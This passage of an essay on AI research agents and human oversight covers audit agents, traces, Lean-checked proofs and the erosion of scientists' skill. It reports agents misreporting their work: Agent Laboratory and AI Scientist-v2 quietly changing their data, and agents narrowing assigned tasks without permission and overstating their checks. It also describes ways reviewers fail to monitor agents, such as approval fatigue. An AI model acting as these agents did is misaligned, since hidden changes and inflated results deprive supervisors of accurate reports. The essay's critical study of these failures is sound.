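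A report omits nearly all of this, usually with good reason, since few readers want to follow dozens of failed attempts. The omission is a problem when the missing material changes what the result means. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two research agents, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, on an invented task of sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. The task was new, so the answers could not have been in the agents' training data.

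In one test, the researchers randomly flipped 20 or 30 percent of the labels, which limited the accuracy an honest method could be expected to reach. Agent Laboratory reported 71 percent accuracy in a run where the limit was 70 percent. Its code for that run used only part of the data. In another run, it generated its own dataset, to save time according to its log. It disclosed neither change in its papers. AI Scientist-v2 cut down or replaced the data in five runs, and it sometimes left that out of its papers too.

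The papers also didn't show how the agents chose which experiments to report. Good practice in machine learning is to set test data aside and use them only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues gave each agent's selection mechanism five candidate studies, then rearranged the test scores so that the study with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. The mechanisms favoured studies with strong test scores even when their other results were weak. A paper that reports only a study chosen this way makes the method look better than it is.

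Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for such faults. It was right 51 percent of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74 percent of the time when also given the logs and code.

Most developers of research systems don't publish what an outsider needs to reproduce a run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems and found public code for 83 percent of them, but traces or random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a program's random choices) for only 38 percent.

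### Faults in the traces

The largest study of traces covers more than 25,000 runs in eight areas, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown ions in a solution. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, labelled the steps in a sample of these runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and recorded which steps depended on which. They then counted patterns:

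| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71 percent |
| The agent obtained a result and carried on without using it | 68 percent |
| The agent stated a hypothesis but designed no experiment to test it | 53 percent |
| The agent revised a belief after a contrary result | 26 percent |
| The agent brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7 percent |

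Ignoring evidence was probably harmless in some cases. Agents ignored results most often in tasks with a known procedure (82 percent of traces), where a result may call for no response. But they still did so in 60 percent of traces from tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses. The three models in the study, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, are also well behind current models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the traces, although its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 25 traces.

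A trace is also limited as evidence because it contains only what the model wrote, and an agent might take a result into account without mentioning it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) avoids this problem by changing the data and checking whether the answer changes. When the researchers withdrew the evidence for the correct answer, Claude agents still earned 77 percent of the benchmark's credit for giving that answer. The agents noticed that the evidence was missing but did not act on what they had noticed. When the researchers reversed the evidence, agents often kept the original answer, and in most of those runs they never mentioned a conflict.

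A scientist may reasonably distrust data that contradict established biology, but is expected to say so. If an agent relies on prior knowledge instead of the data and doesn't disclose this, its report can still look like an analysis of the data. If the conclusion is correct, the report will pass a test that scores only the final answer. The danger is greatest with new results, where prior knowledge is least reliable.

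Agents can also judge their own work too leniently. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 64 submissions by nine agents working on open scientific problems. Agents often took a limited check as proof that they had met a broader requirement. They also changed the assigned work without permission by running fewer experiments, choosing an easier comparison or narrowing the objective. One agent acknowledged in its trace that its method had missed a strict efficiency target and performed worse on all three materials used to test whether it would transfer. Scientists routinely narrow their questions, and often should, but a supervisor needs to know when an agent does so.

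One remedy is to make agents record how likely they consider each hypothesis. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) presents a protocol under which an agent records each hypothesis, its tests, the evidence, and the hypothesis's probability before and after testing. Without the protocol, the agent tested hypotheses and gathered evidence but never stated a belief and revised it. It did both under the protocol, and some hypotheses went from likely to unlikely or the reverse.

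A scientist can check such a record for beliefs that the agent should have revised but didn't. But the agent assigns the probabilities itself, and it can write down an update without having reasoned its way to it. Ríos-García and colleagues would expect keeping the record to do little to improve the reasoning itself, because in their analysis the software around the model accounted for only 1.5 percent of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4 percent for the model's reasoning ability.

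### More papers than people can read

Even a perfect trace helps little if nobody has time to read it. FARS (Fully Automated Research System) is a group of agents that choose topics in AI research, run experiments and write papers. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) reports that FARS began a public run on 12 February 2026 and produced 166 papers in 417 hours, about one every two and a half hours.

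At that rate, a week's output is 67 papers. Assuming a careful review takes three hours, reviewing them all would take about 200 hours, which is full-time work for five people. An agent that finishes a paper in 25 minutes, as Zhu and Wang's economics system can, would write about 400 papers a week and require 30 full-time reviewers. Three hours might be enough to read a paper and look at its code, but probably not to check the trace as well.

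Pal and Mueller's tool, AIMC, helps people decide which papers to read by displaying the papers and their reviews as linked charts. A researcher can see how the scores are distributed, which criticisms tend to occur together, and how the topics change over time. One chart plots each paper's novelty against its review score and divides the papers into four groups at the medians. Papers high on both are candidates for expert review. Novel papers with low scores may contain a good idea that needs a better experiment.

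Among the first 103 FARS papers, the tool found missing related work, weak comparisons with existing methods and poor statistical checks more often in those with low scores. The system's developers could use this to decide what to fix. The tool is less useful for choosing individual papers, because 76 percent of them scored between 5 and 6 out of 10.

The main weakness is that those scores come from PaperReview.ai, an automated reviewer, so an automated system determines which machine-written papers get a person's attention. Pal and Mueller acknowledge that errors in the papers and in the reviews may compound. Automated reviewers can also be more generous than human experts, as they were with NORA's papers. Uniform generosity would do little harm here because the papers would stay in the same order, but a reviewer that misjudged a certain kind of error would do more, ranking papers with that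 error too high or too low to be noticed.

AIMC also uses papers and reviews, not traces, so its charts would not show that an agent had quietly replaced its dataset, as Agent Laboratory did. The novelty score is crude because it is higher for papers with keywords that are rare among the other FARS papers, whether or not the idea is new to science. Pal and Mueller have not yet tested the tool with experts, so nobody knows whether it would lead experts to better papers than a random sample would.

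### Two experiments with audit agents

Another way to handle the volume of the trace is to have an audit agent read it for the scientist. Queen and colleagues tested this in two experiments, one with AI auditors alone and one with people.

For the first, they took the final reports of three research systems that had each built a classifier for variable stars and extracted 50 claims from each report. They had Claude models corrupt 25 of them, for instance by inflating a number, removing a caveat or inventing a validation step. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. An auditor based on GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, then labelled every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

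The score was F1, which combines two proportions:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision, the share of flagged claims that were corrupted. R is recall, the share of corrupted claims that the auditor flagged. F1 is 1 only if the auditor flags every corrupted claim and no others.

The auditor scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's trace and 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored higher, at 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Without the trace, the auditor must have missed most of the corrupted claims, which is unsurprising because a well-made false number looks like a correct one.

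The organisation of the trace also mattered. Auditors did less well with the traces of the other two systems, Kosmos and a general coding agent. One Kosmos claim gave the share of stars with data in a certain colour band as 58.7 percent instead of 44.3, and only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary pointed to another file for the true figure. For the coding agent, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning that the same data had been used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. The evidence was in the trace but scattered across several experiments.

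A score of 0.965 would mean less in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of the claims are likely to be corrupted. Suppose an auditor catches 96 percent of corrupted claims and wrongly flags 4 percent of sound ones. With 25 claims of each kind, its F1 score is 0.96. If only two claims in 50 are corrupted, it will still catch nearly all corrupted claims, but about half of its warnings will be false.

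The experiment also tested only whether the claims matched the trace, so an accurate report of DiscoveryAgent's meaningless gene families would have passed. Queen and colleagues say that the score does not measure scientific correctness.

In the second experiment, people led the audit. Queen and colleagues had 36 errors added to an AI-written paper about the protein work, leaving out any that were obvious or nearly impossible to find. Eight machine-learning researchers, randomly divided into two groups of four, each had an hour to find them. One group had the paper and the code, and could not use AI tools. The other also had the trace and an audit agent to question.

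| | Paper and code | Paper, code, trace and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

Eight people are enough to suggest that the audit agent helped, but not to show how much. Even if every member of the audit group had beaten everyone in the code group, that result would occur by chance once in 70 times, because there are 70 ways to divide eight people into two labelled groups of four. The 14-fold difference depends on the code group having found only one error. If it had found two more, the difference would have been less than fivefold.

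The design also can't separate the effect of the trace from that of the AI assistant, because the audit group had both and the code group had neither. Perhaps any good language model with access to the code would have done as well. A third group with an ordinary AI assistant and no trace would help settle this. And the inserted errors were mismatches between the paper and the record, the kind of error that a program searching the record should find.

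In the code group, four researchers each spent up to an hour with a paper and its code, and together they found one of 36 errors. Conference reviewers often have less information than this. The researchers who had the audit agent did far better, but on average each still missed nine errors in ten.

### Checking the work or delegating the check

A scientist who relies on an audit agent is still checking the work if they test the agent's answers against the paper. In one session, the agent flagged a statistical inconsistency. The participant pointed to figures that supported the paper, and the agent then distinguished between the quantities involved and withdrew its claim. Someone who had copied the claim straight into a list of errors would have delegated the check to the agent and recorded a false error.

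An agent's warnings are easier to check than its reports that everything is fine. The agent can point to a file and a passage to support a warning, and a scientist who can read the code needs only a few minutes to see whether it is justified. When the agent reports that everything is fine, the scientist has no particular passage to open. To confirm that the agent overlooked nothing, the scientist would have to search the whole trace, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. A scientist who accepts such a report has therefore delegated the check, no matter how many questions they asked the agent first.

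As a compromise, the scientist can trace a random sample of the claims that the agent passed by hand. If the agent passed 50 claims and five are false, checking ten would catch at least one of the five only about 69 percent of the time. The sample also gives the scientist an independent idea of how reliable the agent is.

Some errors can't be found by comparing a report with the record. In the gene study, DiscoveryAgent found that a certain class of genes was rich in possible drug targets. A later analysis with audit agents adjusted for how thoroughly scientists had studied each gene, and only the link with small-molecule drugs remained. The original trace contained no such adjustment, so an auditor who only compared the report with the trace would have found nothing wrong. A scientist who knows the field is well placed to ask for this kind of test, but less so if they have only ever read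 summaries.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, a machine can settle whether a result is correct, so we can see what is left for people to do after that. Ding and colleagues place formal proof checkers in the top tier of their scale of verification methods, above software tests and physical experiments.

The best-known checker is Lean. A person or a program writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from what came before. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says this relieves a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result. Lean also lets strangers collaborate. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares the mathematician to a program manager who designs the project while others fill in the gaps.

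That bottleneck became much tighter on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the release as a broad range of new results, some with proofs in Lean. *OpenAI et les maths* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) counts 162 manuscripts with a Lean check, or 22 percent. If each covers a different problem, they cover 44 percent of the problems, close to the 42 percent given in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

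For those results, nobody has to check the proof line by line to know it is valid. The other results still carry the older risks. Leech and colleagues report that within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. They consider this normal at the frontier of mathematics.

A Lean check confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. A definition might be slightly too narrow, or a theorem might contain a condition that nothing satisfies, in which case the proof is valid but applies to nothing. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the OpenAI release matched the original problems.

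Checking the translation into Lean takes much less reading than checking the proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes another release, which came with an index of its twelve main formal statements, so a reader can check the translation by reading those twelve statements instead of 249 pages. This is close to an ideal division of labour, because the machine checks the long proofs perfectly and leaves the person a short task that requires knowing what the question was.

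A person who can check a result may still not understand it. A proof can be correct without showing a reader why the theorem is true, or which part of the argument would work elsewhere. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Fields Medalist Akshay Venkatesh warns that mathematicians may lose direct experience of mathematical understanding. Venkatesh expects AI's impact to be significant, but says that mathematical culture contains "valuable things" that "we should try to keep".

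An earlier OpenAI result shows how people can acquire that understanding afterwards. In May 2026 an internal model solved the planar unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be one unit apart. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ greater than zero. According to noze, OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ could be 0.014. His improvement is better evidence of understanding than any certificate, because he had to work with the argument rather than only accept it.

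Several mathematicians could give that much attention to one proof, but not to 372 problems at once. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs in the October release came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. For the rest, a mathematician can learn that a theorem is true and study the finished proof, but can't see which approaches failed.

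## How delegation can erode attention, understanding and skill

Scientists who delegate their experiments miss many of the failures, as mathematicians do when they receive only finished proofs. Over time, this may erode the scientists' attention, their understanding of the project and their skill. Checkpoints, traces and audit agents are useful only to someone who has all three. Attention can lapse within an hour, understanding of the project can fade over weeks, and skill that takes years to build may weaken within months.

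### Attention during a run

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation*, an article about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. The operator then has to watch a system that seldom fails and take over when it does. Taking over is hard because failures usually arise from something the designers didn't foresee, and the operator has had little recent practice. Bainbridge also saw that the first generation of operators would hide this difficulty because they still had the skills they had learned running the plant by hand. Their successors would never acquire those skills.

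Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call the result the out-of-the-loop problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects it with a loss of situation awareness, which means noticing the relevant facts about a system and understanding what they imply. A chemist who mixed every sample that morning knows that the third one turned cloudy, but one woken by an alert at night has to find that out from the records, if anyone recorded it, before deciding what to do.

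A flight simulator experiment gives an idea of how large the problem can be. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines and missed some faults. Volunteers caught about 33 percent of the missed faults when the system's reliability was constant, and about 82 percent when it alternated between high and low. When monitoring the engines was their only task, people caught the failures efficiently. This weakens the case for delegation, which is meant to let the scientist do something else in the meantime.

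People may also trust the machine over better evidence, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students flew a simulated aircraft with or without a computer that alerted them to events and recommended actions. Students with the computer responded correctly to 59 percent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the computer gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though instruments they knew to be fully reliable contradicted it.

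The effect is smaller in medicine. In a 2012 review, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled studies of computer advice to clinicians and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 11 to 44 percent). The medical figure is probably the better guide to what trained scientists would do, because students in a simplified cockpit simulation have little at stake and no professional knowledge to draw on.

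The kind of task that people hand over matters too. In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments on automation. More automation improved performance and reduced workload as long as the machine worked, but made people worse at coping when it failed. The losses were most likely when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. Self-driving laboratories and research agents choose actions by definition.

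Approval fatigue sets in when an agent asks for permission so often that its user, though formally in the loop, stops reading the requests. Mitchell and colleagues describe related shortcuts among experienced programmers, who assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. The A-Lab's staff could have taken a similar shortcut by accepting a result when the calculated X-ray pattern closely matched the measured one.

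The evidence for approval fatigue is weaker than the evidence for automation bias, because much of it consists of programmers' own complaints. A high approval rate may only mean that the agent is usually right, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at review time instead. If an agent's actions grow more complex and the reviewer spends no longer on them, the reviewer is probably paying less attention. Adding a checkpoint can increase fatigue, which lowers q, the chance that the scientist would catch an error, in the rule for when an agent should ask. The new checkpoint can therefore reduce the value of the others.

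Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train or evaluate agents on whether users approve of their work. A tired user approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so training on such approvals could produce agents whose plans are even easier to approve without scrutiny. This could happen without bad intent if a developer counts approvals as successes. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

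### Understanding over a project

A scientist can stay alert all day and still lose track of why a project is going well. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, published in Nature in 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argue that AI tools encourage three mistaken beliefs:

- Under the illusion of explanatory depth, scientists think they understand a phenomenon better than they do, because a tool predicts it well.
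- Under the illusion of exploratory breadth, they think they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that suit the tool.
- Under the illusion of objectivity, they think the tool has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and the choices of its makers.

Messeri and Crockett fear a science in which "we produce more but understand less". They argue from earlier research in psychology and the social studies of science, and did not test scientists. One illusion they describe is scientists' belief that they are exploring a wider range of hypotheses than they are. This fits Hao and colleagues' finding that AI users' papers cluster where data are plentiful, though the clustering doesn't show how widely those scientists thought they were exploring.

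The first illusion is easier to test, because people's performance with AI can be compared with their performance without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had people solve logic puzzles in three phases, with AI help available only in the second. In the third phase, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, 11 percent fewer than the 3.86 solved by those who had not. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, so this gap is poor evidence that using AI reduced skill. More relevant here, people's scores while using AI consistently overstated how well they did alone afterwards, so anyone who judged their grasp of the puzzles by the second phase would have been too optimistic.

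People also remember less of the work that AI helped them produce. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) asked students to recall a line of code from the programs they had just submitted. Of the 26 students who had worked without AI, 85 percent recalled one accurately, compared with 48 percent of the 29 who had used it. In a later test, 41 percent of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4 percent of the others. The students without AI had also spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks (11.4 minutes against 5.9), which may explain some of the difference.

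Professional AI researchers now describe something similar in their own work. People often repeat their remarks without the context, and some of the remarks are about writing code while others are about reading it.

The best-known remarks come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay that Fortune (2026) attributes to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. One employee had not written any code for about five months, though they may still have been reading it. Another said of days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore," but also spoke of days when everything works well.

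Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, an early developer of the proof checker Lean, writes in the *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research that models drive. Selsam adds, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", in a passage quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

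An OpenAI researcher who posts on X as "roon" goes further. In a post that Bodkin and colleagues also quote, roon says that researchers have no real choice but to ask a second copy of OpenAI's Astra model to read the first copy's output, and that people still read the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. The Decoder reports that roon also expects many developers to admit soon that they don't fully understand the code they submit. The resulting failures would be harder to debug than usual, but roon thinks people would eventually fix them.

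These four people, from two companies, are not a random sample. Anthropic selected its quotations for an essay about how fast AI is advancing, and Selsam's statement is a warning about AI risk. All four are expert programmers who presumably can still read code, and the volume of code is a likely reason they don't. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up. Bodkin and colleagues found a matching change in leading open-source AI projects, where output rose and human review comments per line of code fell.

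It is less clear that these researchers have lost their grasp of the research itself. Selsam says that models have greatly accelerated coding, but sees no clear trend yet in designing experiments or interpreting ambiguous ones. A researcher might know why an experiment matters and what its result implies without having read the program that ran it. But the program may not have done what the researcher intended, as when Agent Laboratory made up its own dataset to save time.

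### Skill over a career

Scientists learn some of what they need to know without reading it or being told. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, which people use but can't fully put into words. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the search for solid battery electrolytes. Experienced researchers know which reagents vary between suppliers and which published recipes need adjustments that nobody wrote down. They may also see that a conductivity reading reflects the shape of the sample much more than the material, or that a result looks too clean.

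People acquire this knowledge by handling materials, making mistakes and working beside someone who already has it. It can affect what happens to a surprising result. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which crystallographers believed to be impossible. Colleagues were hostile for years, but the pattern was real, and Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in 2011. Someone who couldn't tell a faulty measurement from a strange crystal would have had little reason to persist.

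Bisht and colleagues use these examples to argue that language models lack such knowledge because their training texts leave it out. Scientists who only read reports would be in much the same position. But some of this knowledge can be recorded. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, who trained a machine learning model on unpublished failed attempts at chemical synthesis. The model then outperformed experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. A self-driving laboratory that stores every failure may therefore preserve knowledge that a conventional laboratory would lose when a student graduates.

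Such a record doesn't replace contact between people. Another Anthropic employee describes work as a "gift economy of small favors", in which asking a colleague for help created a little awareness of each other's work. Claude is faster, and asking it leaves no favor to return, but each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration". In a laboratory, a new student might first hear that a script's author doesn't trust the detector when asking about the script.

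In the best experiment on whether AI stops people from acquiring a skill, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned programmers to learn a programming library with or without AI. According to InfoQ (2026), the participants were 52 mostly junior engineers who had used Python weekly for at least a year. None of them knew the library, Trio, which helps a program handle several jobs at once. Everyone completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz on the ideas behind the library, reading code and finding errors in it.

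| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 50 percent | 67 percent |
| Average time on the tasks | About 23 minutes | About 25 minutes |

The difference in time could easily be chance (p = 0.39), while the difference in scores probably isn't (p = 0.01). Anthropic's summary of the experiment reports an effect of d = 0.738 on the quiz, so the average scores were about three quarters of a standard deviation apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 77 percent of the people who coded by hand did better than the average AI user. Anthropic researchers ran the trial, and the result goes against the company's commercial interest because it sells AI coding tools.

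The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill most relevant to supervising an agent. This may be because the people without AI ran into more errors. The Decoder reports that they saw significantly more Trio-specific error messages, and that this apparently helped them understand how the library works.

How people used the AI also seemed to matter. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 percent or higher, about the same as the group without AI, whereas those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. The evidence that scientists can keep their skills by asking for explanations is much weaker than the evidence for the main result, because participants chose how to use the AI, and the more curious or able ones may have been the ones asking questions. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) adds that the groups were small and that Shen and Tamkin reported no formal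 test of where the effect was concentrated.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews other experiments, whose results conflict. In trials with a total of 1,222 participants, AI improved people's immediate performance but then lowered their unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. But in a supervised experiment with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

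The two results differ less than they seem to. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while people who had used it to generate text lost their gains once it was gone. Participants again chose how to use the tool, but the same pattern has now appeared in three separate pieces of research, so it is a reasonable working assumption. It is a concern for autonomous research systems because their purpose is to deliver the solution.

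All of this concerns people who were learning something new. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that experts can also lose skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for spotting polyps at the end of 2021, after which doctors did some colonoscopies with the AI and some without it. The researchers compared only the colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced.

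Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the earlier rate. All 19 doctors were experienced, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

The study has no comparison group of clinics that never received the AI, so other changes over the same winter could have contributed, such as busier doctors or differences between patients that the researchers could not adjust for. It also included only nineteen doctors. And a drop within three months could be a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill. Doctors who had come to expect a box around each polyp might have searched less carefully when no boxes appeared, and might have recovered within days of losing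 the AI for good. The study could not distinguish lapsed attention from lost skill, because nobody tested what the doctors could do when they were trying their hardest.

### How far this applies to laboratories

The programming results apply almost directly to research agents that work in software. A computational biologist who lets an agent write the analysis code is delegating the same activity as Shen and Tamkin's participants, and will need the same ability to see why code is wrong. The main difference is that the participants took their quiz straight after two short tasks, while a biologist has years to catch up or fall further behind.

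These findings apply less directly to experimental science. Reading a colonoscopy is a visual search that a doctor repeats many times a week, with a fairly clear idea of what to look for. Some laboratory work is similar, such as screening microscope images or looking for a small peak in a diffraction pattern, and the Polish result is a reason for concern about that work. Deciding that a reaction must follow a different mechanism is a rarer and less repetitive judgement, and neither study measured anything like it.

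The loss could be larger in a laboratory than in these studies because so much laboratory knowledge is tacit. A programmer who has forgotten how a library works can read its documentation, but no manual describes what a bad sample looks like. The loss could instead be smaller, because scientists have more occasions to think about their results than trial participants do. Scientists defend their results in group meetings, write them up and answer reviewers, and many are curious about them.

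No trial appears to have measured what happens to laboratory scientists' understanding or skill when a machine takes over their experiments. Hao and colleagues counted papers and citations, and the AI researchers' remarks are testimony. Eight researchers looked for inserted errors with and without an audit agent, but that study tested the agent and wasn't designed to detect any change in the researchers.

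A large self-driving laboratory could run such a trial by randomly assigning new students to spend their first three months either preparing and analysing samples by hand or supervising the robots. Six months later, it could give both groups the same campaign with several deliberate faults, such as a contaminated powder or a drifting thermometer, and count how many they noticed. The hard part would be finding enough students. With 25 in each group, the trial would be about as large as Shen and Tamkin's and would probably detect only a large effect.

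### Skills that people can afford to lose

Scientists have given up many skills without obvious harm. Few chemists blow their own glassware, and hardly anyone uses logarithm tables. Calculators are the usual example of a harmless loss of skill, and Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies supports it. School pupils' calculating and problem-solving skills improved when calculators were part of both lessons and tests. When tests did not allow calculators, results were mixed, but calculator use did not hinder the development of pupils' mathematical skills.

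A skill is safe to lose if the machine that replaces it is reliable, or if people can check the result in some other way. A calculator almost never makes an arithmetical mistake, so most of its wrong answers come from the person pressing the keys. People can catch these with a rough estimate, which doesn't require long division. Glassblowing is also safe to lose, because anyone can see whether a flask leaks. But the A-Lab's software did make mistakes, and a chemist needed to be able to read diffraction patterns to notice them, so the ability to interpret an ambiguous X-ray pattern isn't safe to lose yet.

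This also answers the argument that people don't need to remember some details. The students who could not recall a line of their own code may have lost nothing, because the code was still on file. A scientist likewise need not memorise which well held which mixture. But a stored detail helps only someone who thinks to look it up. When DiscoveryAgent grouped genes by the first letters of their names, the method was in the trace for anyone to read, but the reader also needed to know enough biology to see that it was absurd.

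Another reply is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions the user has to follow as they happen, and that agents are improving too fast for people's habits to settle. The first point is convincing. The second is harder to assess, because better agents may also make fewer mistakes that anyone has to catch. Their evidence that adaptation isn't working includes self-reports and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but these don't come close to showing that a scientist can no longer check an experiment.

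A more radical reply is that machines can take over the checking as well. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them in advance. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so automated review adds something, but it would still have missed about two thirds. The company was also judging its own product, and it counted only bugs that people had already traced from known incidents, which leaves out any error that nobody noticed.

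### Remedies, and which of them have evidence

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers and employers should share responsibility for keeping people capable. Their position paper lists more than twenty measures but includes no trial of its own. The table shows the measures that seem most useful to a laboratory.

| Remedy | What a laboratory might do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate pauses and committing first | Have the scientist write down a reading of a spectrum before seeing the software's | An online experiment found less over-reliance |
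| Rotation | Return a delegated task to the scientist for a while | A flight simulation found better detection of failures |
| Unaided practice | Have staff regularly do the whole job without AI | Indirect, from experiments on learning |
| Planted errors | Slip a known mistake into the results and see who notices | Measures attention; unclear whether it improves it |
| Breaks and shifts | Limit the hours that one person spends reviewing | No trial with research agents |
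| Monitoring the reviewer | Track how long reviews take and whether people ask for evidence | Partly new proposals without a test |

Deliberate pauses are among the best-supported ways to reduce over-reliance on AI. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard. Scientists probably enjoy it more than most people do, but they may still dislike having to wait.

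Rotation has support from the same line of research as the 1993 flight experiment. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy reported in 1996 that volunteers were poor at noticing failures during their first 40 minutes with an automatic engine monitor. The researchers then had some of them do the task by hand for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, this group caught significantly more of its failures than those who had never taken over. Ten minutes is little time to give up, but the experiment measured attention within a single session, so it doesn't show that a month at the bench each year would preserve a chemist's skill.

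Unaided practice is the only one of these remedies that directly targets the loss of skill, and it has the least direct evidence. Shen and Tamkin's experiment shows that people learn more when they practise without AI, but not how much practice an expert needs to stay competent, so a laboratory would have to guess the amount. It would also have to decide which tasks people should keep practising. The test for safe losses suggests prioritising tasks that people need for checking the machine, such as interpreting raw data, over those that merely used to take up their time.

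A laboratory could plant errors to check whether its reviewers are still catching them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. In research, a planted error could end up in the real results, so someone would have to keep a list and remove them all. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring people's reviews is a form of workplace surveillance. A manager could use the data in performance evaluations, and a reviewer who knows that the software is timing them can leave the window open while doing something else.

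Changing incentives might do as much as any of these. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which researchers would have to explain their work without AI help. As partial support, they cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

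Individual scientists can also change how they use the tools. In the November 2026 blog post *How to be a scientist in the age of AI*, Wouter Mol recommends first asking whether it is important to understand the answer to a question. If it is, Mol has the AI respond with questions and never give the answer outright. Nobody has tested this method, but it resembles the habits of the people who learned most in the experiments. It relies on scientists knowing which answers they need to understand, and Mol warns that people often ask an AI the wrong question without realising it.

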